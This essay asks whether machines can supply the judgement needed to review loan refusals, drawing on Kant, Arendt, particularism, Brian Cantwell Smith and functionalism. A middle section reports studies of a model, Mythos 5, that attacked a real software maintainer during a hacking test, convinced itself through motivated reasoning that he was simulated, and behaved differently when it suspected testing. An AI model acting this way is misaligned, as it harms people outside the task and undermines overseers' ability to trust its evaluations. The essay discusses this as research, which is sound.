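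Kant was thinking mainly of nature and beauty. General principles, such as that every change has a cause, do not determine which particular laws govern the variety of natural things. A naturalist looking for those laws has to assume that nature is orderly enough to understand, as if an intelligence had arranged it to suit human minds. Kant says that reflective judgement gives itself this principle and cannot take it from experience. The principle does not imply that such an intelligence exists.

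Kant did not offer reflective judgement as a method for reaching moral verdicts, since he thought that reason supplies the moral law. Scholars disagree about how to interpret his distinction between determining and reflective judgement. According to Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, they have not settled whether it was already present in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Some treat reflection as a step towards concepts that determining judgement can then use, whereas Dunn argues that it has ends of its own. Anyone who applies the distinction to lending is therefore using Kant's definitions without most of his theory.

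The definitions are still helpful. An assessor who compares the applicant's salary with the minimum income in the lender's policy is using determining judgement, probably without noticing. If a third of the applicant's pay were commission, the assessor would have to decide whether commission counts as income. That is harder, but the assessor would still be applying a rule the lender already has.

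An assessor using reflective judgement would start from her file, see that she left a steady job for a better-paid one, and realise that this matters even though the policy has no category for it. The assessor would then look for a description that fits her and others like her, such as "applicants who are new to their job because they moved to a better one". Once the lender adds this description to its policy, the next assessor only has to apply it.

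The lender will still need reflective assessors even as its policy grows, because new kinds of case keep appearing. A policy written for salaried employees, for example, had no category for couriers who get their work through an app. Somebody also has to notice the rare file that needs a new category, and the lender can't predict which one it will be.

Writers on auditing also use "reflective judgement", but more loosely, to mean reconsidering a first conclusion. An auditor who accepts management's provision for a lawsuit and rereads the lawyers' letter the next morning has been reflective in this sense. But if she only checked the figure against the same accounting rule again, her judgement was determining in Kant's sense both times. The FRC's safeguard of having one model review another's work provides this kind of reconsideration. It may catch many errors, but it is not evidence that either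 model can find a consideration the rules omit.

### Judging among other people

The political theorist Hannah Arendt adapted Kant's account of beauty to explain how people judge politics and conduct, where she thought they often have precedents but no general rules. In *The Crisis in Culture* (1961), she argues that a person judges by considering a matter from others' standpoints, and that the judgement is valid only for those whose standpoints the person has considered.

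In her lectures on moral philosophy from the 1960s, she imagines looking at a slum dwelling. She does not see the general idea of misery in the building itself, but reaches it by imagining how she would feel if she had to live there. Her conclusion may differ from that of the residents, because time and hopelessness may have dulled their outrage. So she is neither polling the residents nor trying to share their feelings. An assessor using the same method might conclude that the refusal was wrong even if the applicant had accepted it as the way banks behave. The assessor would also have to consider the refusal from the standpoint of other borrowers, who pay for defaults through higher interest rates.

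Hans-Georg Gadamer doubted that anybody can get very far from the outlook they grew up with. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argues that people can understand something new only through inherited prejudgements, most of which they could never list. Applying a law is one of his main examples. A judge who applies a statute to an unforeseen case has to work out what it means there, and the decision adds something to the law. In the same way, if the lender's staff decide that a job continues through a takeover, they add slightly to what "current job" means from then on.

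Arendt agreed that nobody could live without prejudices, but she thought people could examine one that no longer fit their experience. The loan officers who once expected a husband's signature on a married woman's application had inherited a prejudgement. Considering the application from the woman's point of view might have led them to question it.

A language model also inherits prejudgements from its training text. On Gadamer's account, this gives it some of what understanding requires, but he also thinks understanding belongs to a life with a past and an open future. Arendt's account is harder for a machine to satisfy, because her judge is one person among others and seeks their agreement. Her account may explain why we would want a judge whom people can argue with and hold responsible more than it shows who can find the right answer.

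### Whether ethics is codifiable

A body of judgements is codifiable if someone could state it in full as rules that can be applied without further judgement. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell denies that ethics is codifiable. He argues that however carefully people write down their view of what virtue requires, there will be cases where applying the code mechanically seems wrong to them. He says this can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because no formula could capture their view.

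Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he defends moral particularism, the position that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. His main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If Ann borrows a book from Ben, she normally has a reason to return it to him. Dancy thinks that if she then learns Ben stole it from the library, she has no reason to return it to him, not even one that the library's claim outweighs.

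Time in a job seems to work like this. A few months may be a warning sign in someone who keeps getting dismissed, but it means little for a film electrician who moves from one production to the next. The refused applicant has been in the job only a short time because they got a better one. The lender could write a clause for each of these cases, but McDowell and Dancy would not expect the list to be complete.

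Brad Hooker replies to the particularists in *Moral Particularism* (2000) that a principle can hold in every case without deciding every case. Having promised to do something may always be a reason to do it, even if a stronger reason sometimes outweighs it. Hooker also argues that people need to rely on one another, and that it is hard to rely on somebody who might decide that a promise counts for nothing. Borrowers have a similar interest in rules. An applicant who knows about the twelve-month rule can wait four months and then apply, but she can't plan around whatever an assessor will perceive in her file. This is a good reason for the lender to have a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy always gives the right answer. When principles conflict, somebody still has to judge which matters more in that case.

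Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that even if a fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another, it doesn't follow that there are no moral principles. A principle can specify when a fact counts as a reason. For example, somebody might hold that the pleasure an act produces always counts in its favour unless it is pleasure in another person's suffering. The relevance of pleasure then depends on the context, as Dancy says it does, but the principle is still general. If nobody can list all the exceptions, the principle can include a clause such as "unless some other feature of the situation prevents this".

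I think a lender would find that clause true but unhelpful, because an assessor who uses it has to judge whether anything in the file triggers it.

 Ridge and McKeever have a good answer to Dancy, then, but principles of this kind are not codifiable, and premise 2 needs only that.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make the reply that matters most for machines. Two acts cannot differ in rightness unless they also differ in some other way, so each right act is right because of features we could describe without moral words. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common for a learner to pick up, people could only guess at new cases. They do better than guess, so right acts must share a pattern.

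McDowell could accept that there is a pattern but deny that outsiders can see it. Somebody with no sense of humour might study a list of funny remarks for years and still be unable to add to it. He thinks moral words are similar, and only people who share the concerns behind them can tell which new cases they apply to. Even so, people with a sense of humour are reacting to something in the remarks. A pattern that learners can pick up but nobody can write down would satisfy Jackson, Pettit and Smith and be consistent with McDowell's claim that ethics cannot be codified.

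Lawyers have long wished for judgement to be written down as rules. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who in 1921 imagined an ideal code with a just rule "for every conceivable situation". Cardozo thought people lacked the foresight to write one. A machine that learned the pattern from cases might serve the same purpose without anybody having to write the code.

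### Machines that learn from examples

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, and uses back-propagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this with more examples. Eventually the network can recognise a cat in a photograph it was not trained on, although nobody has written a rule for recognising cats. Kant thought that the mind's way of connecting a concept such as "dog" with actual dogs was "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul". Engineers have built systems that make this connection without first finding out how people do it.

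Such systems expose an ambiguity in premise 2. A trained network is a long list of numbers with instructions for doing arithmetic on them, and a computer carries out those instructions without any judgement. If the numbers and instructions count as rules, a network that always assessed loans rightly would show that rightness in lending is codifiable, and premise 2 would be false. If "rules" instead means rules about loans that a compliance officer could read and follow, premise 2 may be true, but it is no objection to a network that doesn't work by following such rules. On either reading, premise 2 cannot exclude machine evaluators without separate support for premise 3.

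Philosophers are still arguing about what "machine" should mean here. Yuk Hui's *Kant Machine* asks whether a machine can know, judge and act morally. In July, e-flux (2026) published a response that finds the main difficulty in Hui's concept of a machine.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people learn moral distinctions without principles. Marcello Guarini tested this in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) by training a small network to classify descriptions of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. He concluded that a system could classify some non-trivial cases without explicitly using principles. But people also revise their classifications, for example when they notice they have treated two similar cases differently and look for a justification. Guarini argued that principles best explain how people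 make these revisions. His network was tiny by current standards, and a language model can at least produce the kind of comparison he had in mind.

Examples also don't settle how a network should judge new cases, just as the terms given in Wittgenstein's series didn't settle how to continue it. Suppose a loan file records ten yes-or-no facts, so that there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible kinds of file, and a refusal could be right or wrong for each. If the network is given the correct verdict for 1,000 kinds, the other 24 remain open, and $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, patterns of verdicts still fit every example. The network will judge those 24 kinds one way rather than another only because its design and training favour some patterns over others.

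People, like networks, have to favour some patterns over others, but they share a biology and much of their upbringing, so they tend to favour similar ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a good reason to think that there is a pattern for people to learn, but a network trained on people's verdicts may have learned a different one. Its verdicts are most likely to differ from people's in unusual cases, where examples are scarce and an assessor's judgement matters most.

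Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained an early system called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). It gave the expected verdict on 92.8% of the test examples it had not seen. Yet it said that killing a "tyrant" was wrong and that killing a "Tyrant" was okay, so its verdicts depended partly on capital letters. Current models are far more capable than Delphi, but a model that scores highly on ordinary cases may still behave oddly on others.

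Language models routinely discuss documents written after their training ended. The German article *Kritik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) therefore goes too far in arguing that neural networks depend totally on their training data and so are blind to everything new, including in matters of judgement. A narrower and more plausible worry is that a model trained on old loan files may have learned that irregular pay means risk, and may keep treating it that way after many reliable people have started getting their work through apps. A loan officer trained on the same files would have the same problem, and either of them might correct it by reading what a courier had written about her earnings.

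Lucy makes a different objection, that predicting verdicts is not the same as reaching them. He discusses a program by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%. It used common words and phrases in the case reports, so it could predict decisions without working out what human rights law requires. Lucy argues that using algorithms to decide hard cases would replace adjudication with something else. His argument is persuasive for programs that only forecast. A machine evaluator that sets out the considerations for and against a refusal comes closer to what a judge does, provided those considerations actually affect its verdict.

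### Where a machine's purposes come from

Another defence of human judgement, which covers neural networks as well as written rules, is that a network's purpose comes from people. People choose the data, label the examples or decide what to reward, and then interpret the output. Even when a network sorts unlabelled data into groups, somebody collected the data for a reason and has to decide whether the groups are interesting. On this view, calculation can't replace judgement, because it relies on earlier human judgements in a fixed form and is useless until somebody exercises judgement again. The argument is also that a human judge can question the categories in which a problem is presented, while a network stays within the framework of its data.

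An attempt to model Kant's theory of beauty illustrates the point about purpose. *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* (beim Graben, 2024) describes two networks that train against each other. One generates images or music, and the other tries to tell them from real examples. Beim Graben compares the first to imagination and the second to understanding, and he treats the state they settle into as an analogue of the mental harmony that Kant thought people experience as beauty. He does not present the analogy as a literal reading of Kant. But people chose the formula that defines success for both networks, whereas Kant held that reflective judgement gives itself its own principle.

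The argument from borrowed purposes implies that if the lender trains an evaluator on its officers' past verdicts, it has in effect decided that those verdicts were right. Nobody could tell this from the evaluator's output, so anyone relying on the evaluator needs to know whose verdicts it was trained on and who chose them.

However, if the argument for premise 3 is that judges must be the source of their own purposes, it excludes human assessors too. A compliance officer learned fairness and the aim of avoiding bad loans from her parents, teachers and employer. Kant's judge applies laws that other people made, and on Gadamer's account nobody could understand anything without this kind of inheritance.

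Defenders of human judgement could reply that people make inherited purposes their own by questioning them and sometimes giving them up. An officer who learned to ask for a husband's signature could come to think the practice unjust. Whether someone can question a purpose is a better test than where the purpose came from, though many officers presumably failed it for years. A language model can pass this test, at least outwardly. Given the lender's policy and the refused applicant's file, it can argue that the twelve-month rule defeats its own aim. The model learned to criticise rules from people's writing, and the officer also learned to do so from other people.

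The officer will probably remember the case when a similar file arrives the following week, and she may start pressing for a change in the policy. A model won't carry the lesson over unless its developers give it memory or train it again. They can do both, so this is not a permanent limit on machines. A deeper objection is that the model has nothing at stake in whether its criticism is correct. Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith each use a version of this objection to distinguish judgement from calculation.

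## Whether judgement requires caring about the result

A compliance officer who upholds a bad refusal may worry about it afterwards, or at least about what her manager will say, while a language model that makes the same mistake goes on to process the next file. Several writers think this difference establishes premise 3, that machines cannot supply the judgement needed when the rules don't settle a case. If judging a case requires caring how it turns out, and machines don't care about anything, then a machine evaluator cannot judge whether the refusal was right, however often its verdicts are correct.

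### Weizenbaum and Haugeland

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. It worked from a short script, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that similar programs would soon treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He was arguing partly against John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who thought that judges know nothing that we cannot tell a computer.

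Weizenbaum admitted that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right. But he thought they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". People learn what loss or humiliation is by having bodies and families and by knowing that they will die. A machine would develop in response to different problems, so he expected even a very intelligent one to remain alien to human concerns. This is an argument about what people ought to delegate, so a machine that assessed loans perfectly would not refute it, and it gives little support to the claim that no machine could assess them well.

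The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". He was explaining why programs struggled to understand ordinary stories. Readers can follow a story about a man who humiliates himself at a party, he argued, because they have a self-image to protect. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains the remark as meaning that computers have no "skin in the game".

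### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Toronto, developed Haugeland's remark into a theory in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk by Smith on the same subject, defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. By "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that he did not mean detached, since a judge in his sense has to care about the world.

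Smith's argument starts from the idea that the world does not come divided into things. How many islands there are in an archipelago depends on whether one counts every rock that stays above water at high tide. Before people can reason about the world, they have to find it intelligible as islands, jobs or debts, which Smith calls registering it. In the lender's file, the applicant's working life is registered as a list of jobs with start dates. Early AI programs worked with symbols for objects that programmers had already picked out. Neural networks start from something much closer to raw detail, such as the pixels of a photograph, and Smith thinks this is why they have done better. But Mitchell says language models get the world "on a silver platter", because the people who wrote their training text had already registered it.

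A judge also has to distinguish a thing from a description of it. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes an example from the book. Somebody tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith complains that the computer doesn't notice the swap and also has no way of understanding that there was anything to notice. For the computer, the stick is just whatever fits the description "the stick in the slot". Similarly, a good loan assessor remembers that an applicant's file may describe her badly. If the file doesn't match her, the assessor should correct it, which Smith calls deferring to the world.

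Finally, Smith argues that a system "must care about the difference" between right and wrong, or appearance and reality, and not just be able to tell them apart. Something has to be at stake for the system, and it has to be committed to getting the world right.

Reckoning is processing symbols without any of this. People can interpret a reckoning system's outputs as being about loans or borrowers, but the system is not trying to be faithful to any loan or borrower. Smith expected reckoning systems, including neural networks, to change the world, so he does not use the word as an insult. He allows that something other than a human being could have judgement, but claims that no existing or proposed approach to AI had begun to work out how to build it. So even if he is right, premise 3 is true only of the machines we know how to make.

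He was also writing before chatbots became common, and some of his examples are dated. If the sticks looked alike, a person wouldn't notice the swap either, but once told about it she would realise that the file had gone to the wrong place. A current language model, given the same story, can explain that too, and can explain that a loan file may misdescribe the applicant. Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict still holds, because chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires without having a self for which anything is at stake. If Mitchell is right, Smith's argument now depends mainly on caring, since machines can at least state the other distinctions.

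Smith's account is least definite on this point. Keer finds it hard to tell which parts of it describe a specific mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. Smith also wants judgement to keep its everyday meaning, as the thing people lack when they ignore the consequences of what they do, and he compares it to Aristotle's practical wisdom. But caring about the result doesn't guarantee judgement in this sense. A successful fraudster would make a terrible auditor, even though he knows exactly which invoices are real, has a great deal at stake and cares intensely about the difference.

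### Right answers without the right reasons

Another version of the argument concerns why a decision-maker reaches a decision. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser apply it to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a sociopath who is completely unmoved by the harm he does to others. His country happens to be fighting a just war, and he enlists and kills only legitimate targets. Many people would be uneasy about sending him, although he does nothing that a good soldier wouldn't do. They suggest this is because he does not act for the reasons that justify the killing, and they think an autonomous weapon has the same defect. Some philosophers hold that acting for a reason requires a suitable belief and desire, and others that it requires treating some consideration as counting in favour of the act. Purves,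 Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine cannot meet either requirement.

Their conclusion would apply to a machine evaluator that correctly called the refusal wrong, though the unease is surely weaker when nobody dies. Saving lives can also outweigh the unease. If the sociopath reliably spared more civilians than any other available soldier, a general who kept him at home would have to justify that decision to the families of the civilians killed.

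In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) makes a similar case against AI judges that does not depend on their making mistakes. Afrouzi imagines a Martian physicist who predicts a human judge's decisions by tracing every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" that predicts them from patterns in earlier texts. Each can write out, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have given, including the reasons. Suppose one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If they answer truthfully, the Martian will talk about particles and the monster about which characters tend to follow which. Neither answer would be an attempt to justify taking Tom's money. Afrouzi thinks an AI judge would be in the same position, because it works by statistical correlation and the reasons it prints are not the basis of its decision.

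This objection applies only to some uses of machines. An economist's market forecast only needs to be accurate, so the monster could replace the economist. But Afrouzi holds that a judge owes people a decision made on grounds that could justify it, and suggests that loan decisions may have to meet a similar requirement.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees, arguing that if AI judges write persuasive arguments for their decisions, it does not matter how they reached them. Afrouzi replies that bystanders can often find a justification for a decision after the fact, but that this does not make it the basis of the decision. Afrouzi adds that in many legal cases several outcomes would be defensible and none is right in advance. The court's decision becomes the right one partly because the court reached it through a defensible process in which reasons decide cases. This is Afrouzi's best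 point, and it also applies to lending. Even if approving and refusing the loan would both be acceptable, the applicant can reasonably expect somebody to have chosen for a reason.

The weak step is from "the machine works by correlation" to "reasons play no part in its decision". An assessor could test this by giving a machine evaluator two copies of the applicant's file that differ only in why she left her last job. In one she left for better pay, and in the other her employer dismissed her. Another pair could differ only in her surname. If, over thousands of files, the verdict changed with the reason for leaving but not with the surname, and matched the evaluator's written explanation, then an applicant's reason for leaving would be affecting the verdict much as it should affect a good loan officer's.

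Afrouzi would still call this correlation, but also allows that a machine might understand what it writes, engage in moral reasoning and perhaps even be conscious. It is hard to see what such a machine would still lack. One could equally object that a human judge's neurons have no concept of justification. Afrouzi answers that this confuses two levels of description. Neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, whereas judges justify their decisions through conscious reasoning. On Afrouzi's view, this reasoning cannot be reduced to neurons in the way that an algorithm can be reduced to circuits. The argument depends on that last claim, which many philosophers would dispute.

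### Probable words

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgement into seven stages, starting with perception, and compares each with a step in a language model's processing. In the last stage, a person reaches a verdict in light of her values, her reputation and the consequences of being wrong, which can include losing a friend or a job. At the corresponding step, a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

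Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. They think the problem would remain even if every answer were accurate, because people would still be accepting conclusions that nobody had evaluated.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the output correctly, but they don't say what the probabilities depend on. Suppose a model evaluating the loan decision has written "the refusal was" in its report and must now assign probabilities to "right" and "wrong". These might depend on why the applicant changed jobs, on her surname, or on how often the word "wrong" appears in reports of that kind. In each case the model would be predicting the next word. A loan officer who gives her verdict aloud is moving her tongue and lips in sequence, and nobody takes that to mean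 she hasn't thought about it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the person by her values and the model by its arithmetic, which is the confusion of levels that Afrouzi warns against.

They also argue that a model cannot suspend judgement, because it must always output something. But that output can be a request for help, as in the FRC's example of a tool that reads sales contracts. People would need to test whether a model asks at the right moments.

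They are more convincing when they say that a model's errors have no repercussions for it. A developer may retrain or withdraw a model that assesses loans badly, but the model has no salary or friends to lose. They also need to show that an assessor without such stakes must judge badly, or is not judging at all.

### A standard that people also miss

One objection to Smith's very demanding idea of judgement is that people often fail to meet it too. Smith accepts this, and presents judgement as an ideal that people have developed over thousands of years and do not achieve in every act of thought. But if the ideal is the reason for having a person review refused loans, it isn't enough that people can reach it. The applicant needs to know how often compliance officers do, and what happens to borrowers when they don't.

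Standards of intelligence have also tended to shift as machines improved. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people regarded feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the foundation of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed calculation as mindless. Someone who now thinks caring is central to judgement may be right, or may just be naming something that machines are not yet known to have.

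Smith wrote that he was terrified of people relying on reckoning where a situation needs judgement, and of their being so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect nothing more of one another. To avoid the first, people need a way to tell which tasks need judgement, and he does not provide one. A loan officer spends much of the day comparing figures with thresholds, which is reckoning even when a person does it. Deciding whether commission counts as income is harder to classify. If a machine did it well, people might well conclude that the task had been reckoning all along. Some philosophers would draw the boundary politically, around matters on which citizens need to consider one another's standpoints, as Arendt thought they should. A lender would find that criterion difficult to apply to individual files.

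Some moral theories don't accept the division. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith traces AI's original idea of intelligence to Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare. On their view, finding it is an extremely hard calculation, and an assessor who cared about the applicant in front of her might do it worse by forgetting the borrowers who pay for defaults.

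The most practical objection is that reliability may matter more than caring about the result. People choosing between two assessors can compare how often each makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. A machine does not resent an applicant or want to leave early. If it made better decisions, an applicant would gain little from being assessed by a person who cared about her case but was more likely to get it wrong.

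This is persuasive where people can count the mistakes, as they can with forecasts of default. They cannot count wrong refusals in the same way, and a reviewer may meet a kind of case that no test included. People then rely on what they know of an assessor's concerns. They expect someone who cares about treating borrowers fairly to examine an unusual file more closely, even if no procedure requires it. Caring is therefore a reason to trust an assessor where there is no track record, but anything else that made a machine examine the file more closely would serve the same purpose.

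### Caring as a disposition

Functionalists would say that such a machine does care. They define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads the system to do. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that makes an animal withdraw, protect the injured part and avoid the same thing in future. On this view, somebody who cares about treating borrowers fairly is disposed to notice facts that affect them, investigate when something seems wrong, give something up to avoid harming them, and change her mind when she learns that she has harmed them. A machine with all of these dispositions would care about borrowers, whatever it was made of and even if the dispositions came from training.

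Afrouzi discusses a related idea of Daniel Dennett's, the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can take this stance towards a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be warmer. Afrouzi concludes that being able to describe a machine in this way is no evidence that it has beliefs or desires. Dennett argued instead, in *True Believers* (1981), that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system lets us predict a wide range of its behaviour reliably, then it has them, and there is no further fact to discover. The thermostat is a marginal case because attributing desires to it lets us predict so little.

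People often object that a machine might only be imitating concern. Functionalists can tell imitated concern from real concern if they look at what happens outside the performance. An actor playing a worried doctor says all the right things and has no interest in the patient, but his dispositions differ from a doctor's. If somebody in the audience collapses, he will probably call for a doctor.

A harder objection is that caring has to feel like something, so a system with every relevant disposition but no experience might not really care about anyone. Philosophers have not settled this. For assessment, though, only the dispositions seem to matter. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing about her patient but still check a dose again because it looks high, which is the kind of care the patient needs from her at that moment.

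Afrouzi says that the argument against AI judges is compatible with functionalism, because AI and human judges are not functionally the same. An AI may talk like a human judge without acting like one. This makes the dispute about fact rather than the nature of minds, since researchers can compare what a machine says with what it does.

### When a model's answers and actions come apart

In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real person in July, while the institute was testing the hacking abilities of several models. The person maintained a piece of software and had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

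*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better information would have stopped the attack. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They gave the model each version and let it continue the task, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave it each version and asked whether attacking the maintainer was within the scope of the test and would harm a real person.

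With about four additions, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But the additions had no effect on how often it attacked. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when, if asked, they would say that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

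Mythos 5 may not have believed the attack was wrong when it carried it out, because it often reasoned during the task that the maintainer was simulated. It may have had no settled view, and reached one conclusion when asked and another while working. Some of its arguments were very poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who programs with such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of invalid argument, and all of those they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than the same company's less capable models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete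 the task.

Smith's defenders could take this as confirmation, since the model could state the difference between a person and a persona but the difference did not matter to it. The case resembles the USB stick example, except that the system can now explain the swap and still carries on copying. The evidence fits Haugeland's remark less well. If nothing mattered to the model, it is hard to see why its mistakes would all favour the conclusion that let it continue. In the functionalist's sense, it did seem to care about finishing, like an auditor who persuades himself that management's figure is reasonable because the accounts are due tonight.

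Sixteen pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer did not reduce the attacks, but adding an explicit prohibition stopped them in 22 of 25 runs. On this evidence, the rule influenced the model's behaviour far more than the reason for it did. An assessor that behaved this way would be good at checking whether rules were followed but poor at noticing when a lender's policy had led to a wrong refusal. However, this was one model on one kind of task, and 25 runs is a small sample.

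People sometimes fail to act on their stated views, so the same failure in a system does not prove that it is incapable of judgement. John Darley and Daniel Batson, in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, on a route that took them past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told they were late. Some were on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference. Presumably nearly all of the students would have said that one should help a man in that condition, but having a task to finish seems to have kept many of them from acting on that view.

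Not all models behave like Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 carried the attack through in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5's written reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. If those obstacles disappeared, the two might behave very differently, so a functionalist who wants to know which of them cares about outsiders has to find out what each would do in that case.

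Caring in the functionalist's sense includes what a system does when it thinks nobody is checking, so it is difficult to assess in a model that can recognise a test. The problem is growing. Anthropic's later models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. They also had to rely on the models' written reasoning and could not independently check that it drove the behaviour.

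### Whether the verdict needs a judge who cares

A machine evaluator's situation is often closer to the interview than to the task. If a lender gives a model the applicant's file and asks whether the refusal was right, the model only has to answer and doesn't have to act on its answer. Mythos 5 could usually answer correctly in the interview once it had enough evidence, so a system might be dangerous as an agent and still be useful for assessing refusals one at a time.

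The advantage may disappear if the lender turns assessment into a long task. Suppose it tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of ten thousand complaints by Friday, and each refusal the agent overturns means more work. An agent with Mythos 5's tendencies might start finding reasons why the refusals were justified. Its stated views on fairness would probably still be excellent, so the lender would have to test it by adding files with known faults to the backlog and checking how it handled them.

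For many purposes, a verdict only needs to be correct. Parents rely on a thermometer's reading even though the thermometer doesn't care whether their child has a fever. If a machine evaluator finds that the lender has been refusing people who moved to better jobs, the lender can check the argument and change its policy, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on where it came from. Even if expressivists are right that calling a refusal wrong expresses disapproval, a machine with no attitudes could still point out the facts that would lead thoughtful people to disapprove.

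So the case for premise 3 as a matter of principle is weak. Smith's argument covers only the machines people know how to build, and Afrouzi's depends on a disputed view of how conscious reasoning relates to the brain. Any assessor should still base its verdict on the considerations that make a refusal right or wrong, including in strange cases and under pressure to finish. Caring about borrowers is one thing that motivates people to do this, and a machine would need some other source of motivation that worked as well.

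The applicant may still want a person to consider her case. She might feel that whoever judges her reason for leaving a safe job should have faced that decision too. Weizenbaum would have agreed with her. But her claim is about who is entitled to judge her, and she could make it even if she accepted the machine's verdict as correct.

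## How well machines evaluate when they are tested

Today's machines might judge badly even if nothing in principle stops a machine from judging well. Premise 3 would then be true in fact, and a lender choosing an assessor this year could rely on it even if philosophers still disagree about what caring is.

Researchers need an answer key to mark an evaluator's verdicts, and the key itself can be wrong. If anyone can check the answers, someone will probably find a mistake in the key. But where the rules don't settle a case, the key only records what other people decided, so when an evaluator disagrees with it, either the evaluator or the key may be wrong.

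### Answers that people can check

An answer key can be wrong even when anyone with the training can redo the calculation. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six sets of physics problems that researchers use to test models. All six had errors in their problems or reference solutions, and these errors accounted for 63% of the apparent model failures the experts examined. On two of the sets, grading mistakes were the main cause of these apparent failures.

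In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. On two of the sets, the experts repaired faulty problems where they could, by correcting the solution or adding a missing assumption so that the problem had a single answer. They concluded that the tests had substantially understated how well leading models solve well-defined physics problems.

A model can win an argument with a physicist because both can redo the calculation, but nobody can settle the refused applicant's case that way. Even in physics, the models' advantage shrinks when the question is less well defined. The same researchers tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents made considerably less progress than similar agents had made on open problems in mathematics.

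Checking whether a source supports a claim is closer to what an assessor does. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the researchers built to help AI agents analyse brain scans. To find out whether it improved the agents' citations, they had three language models each judge whether a cited source fully supported a claim, supported part of it or was about something else. The researchers then checked by hand a random fifth of the results from this test and two smaller ones. They agreed with the machine's verdict on 261 of 272 items, or 96%. The other 11 were differences of degree, mostly over sources that a model had called unrelated and the human reviewer thought gave partial support.

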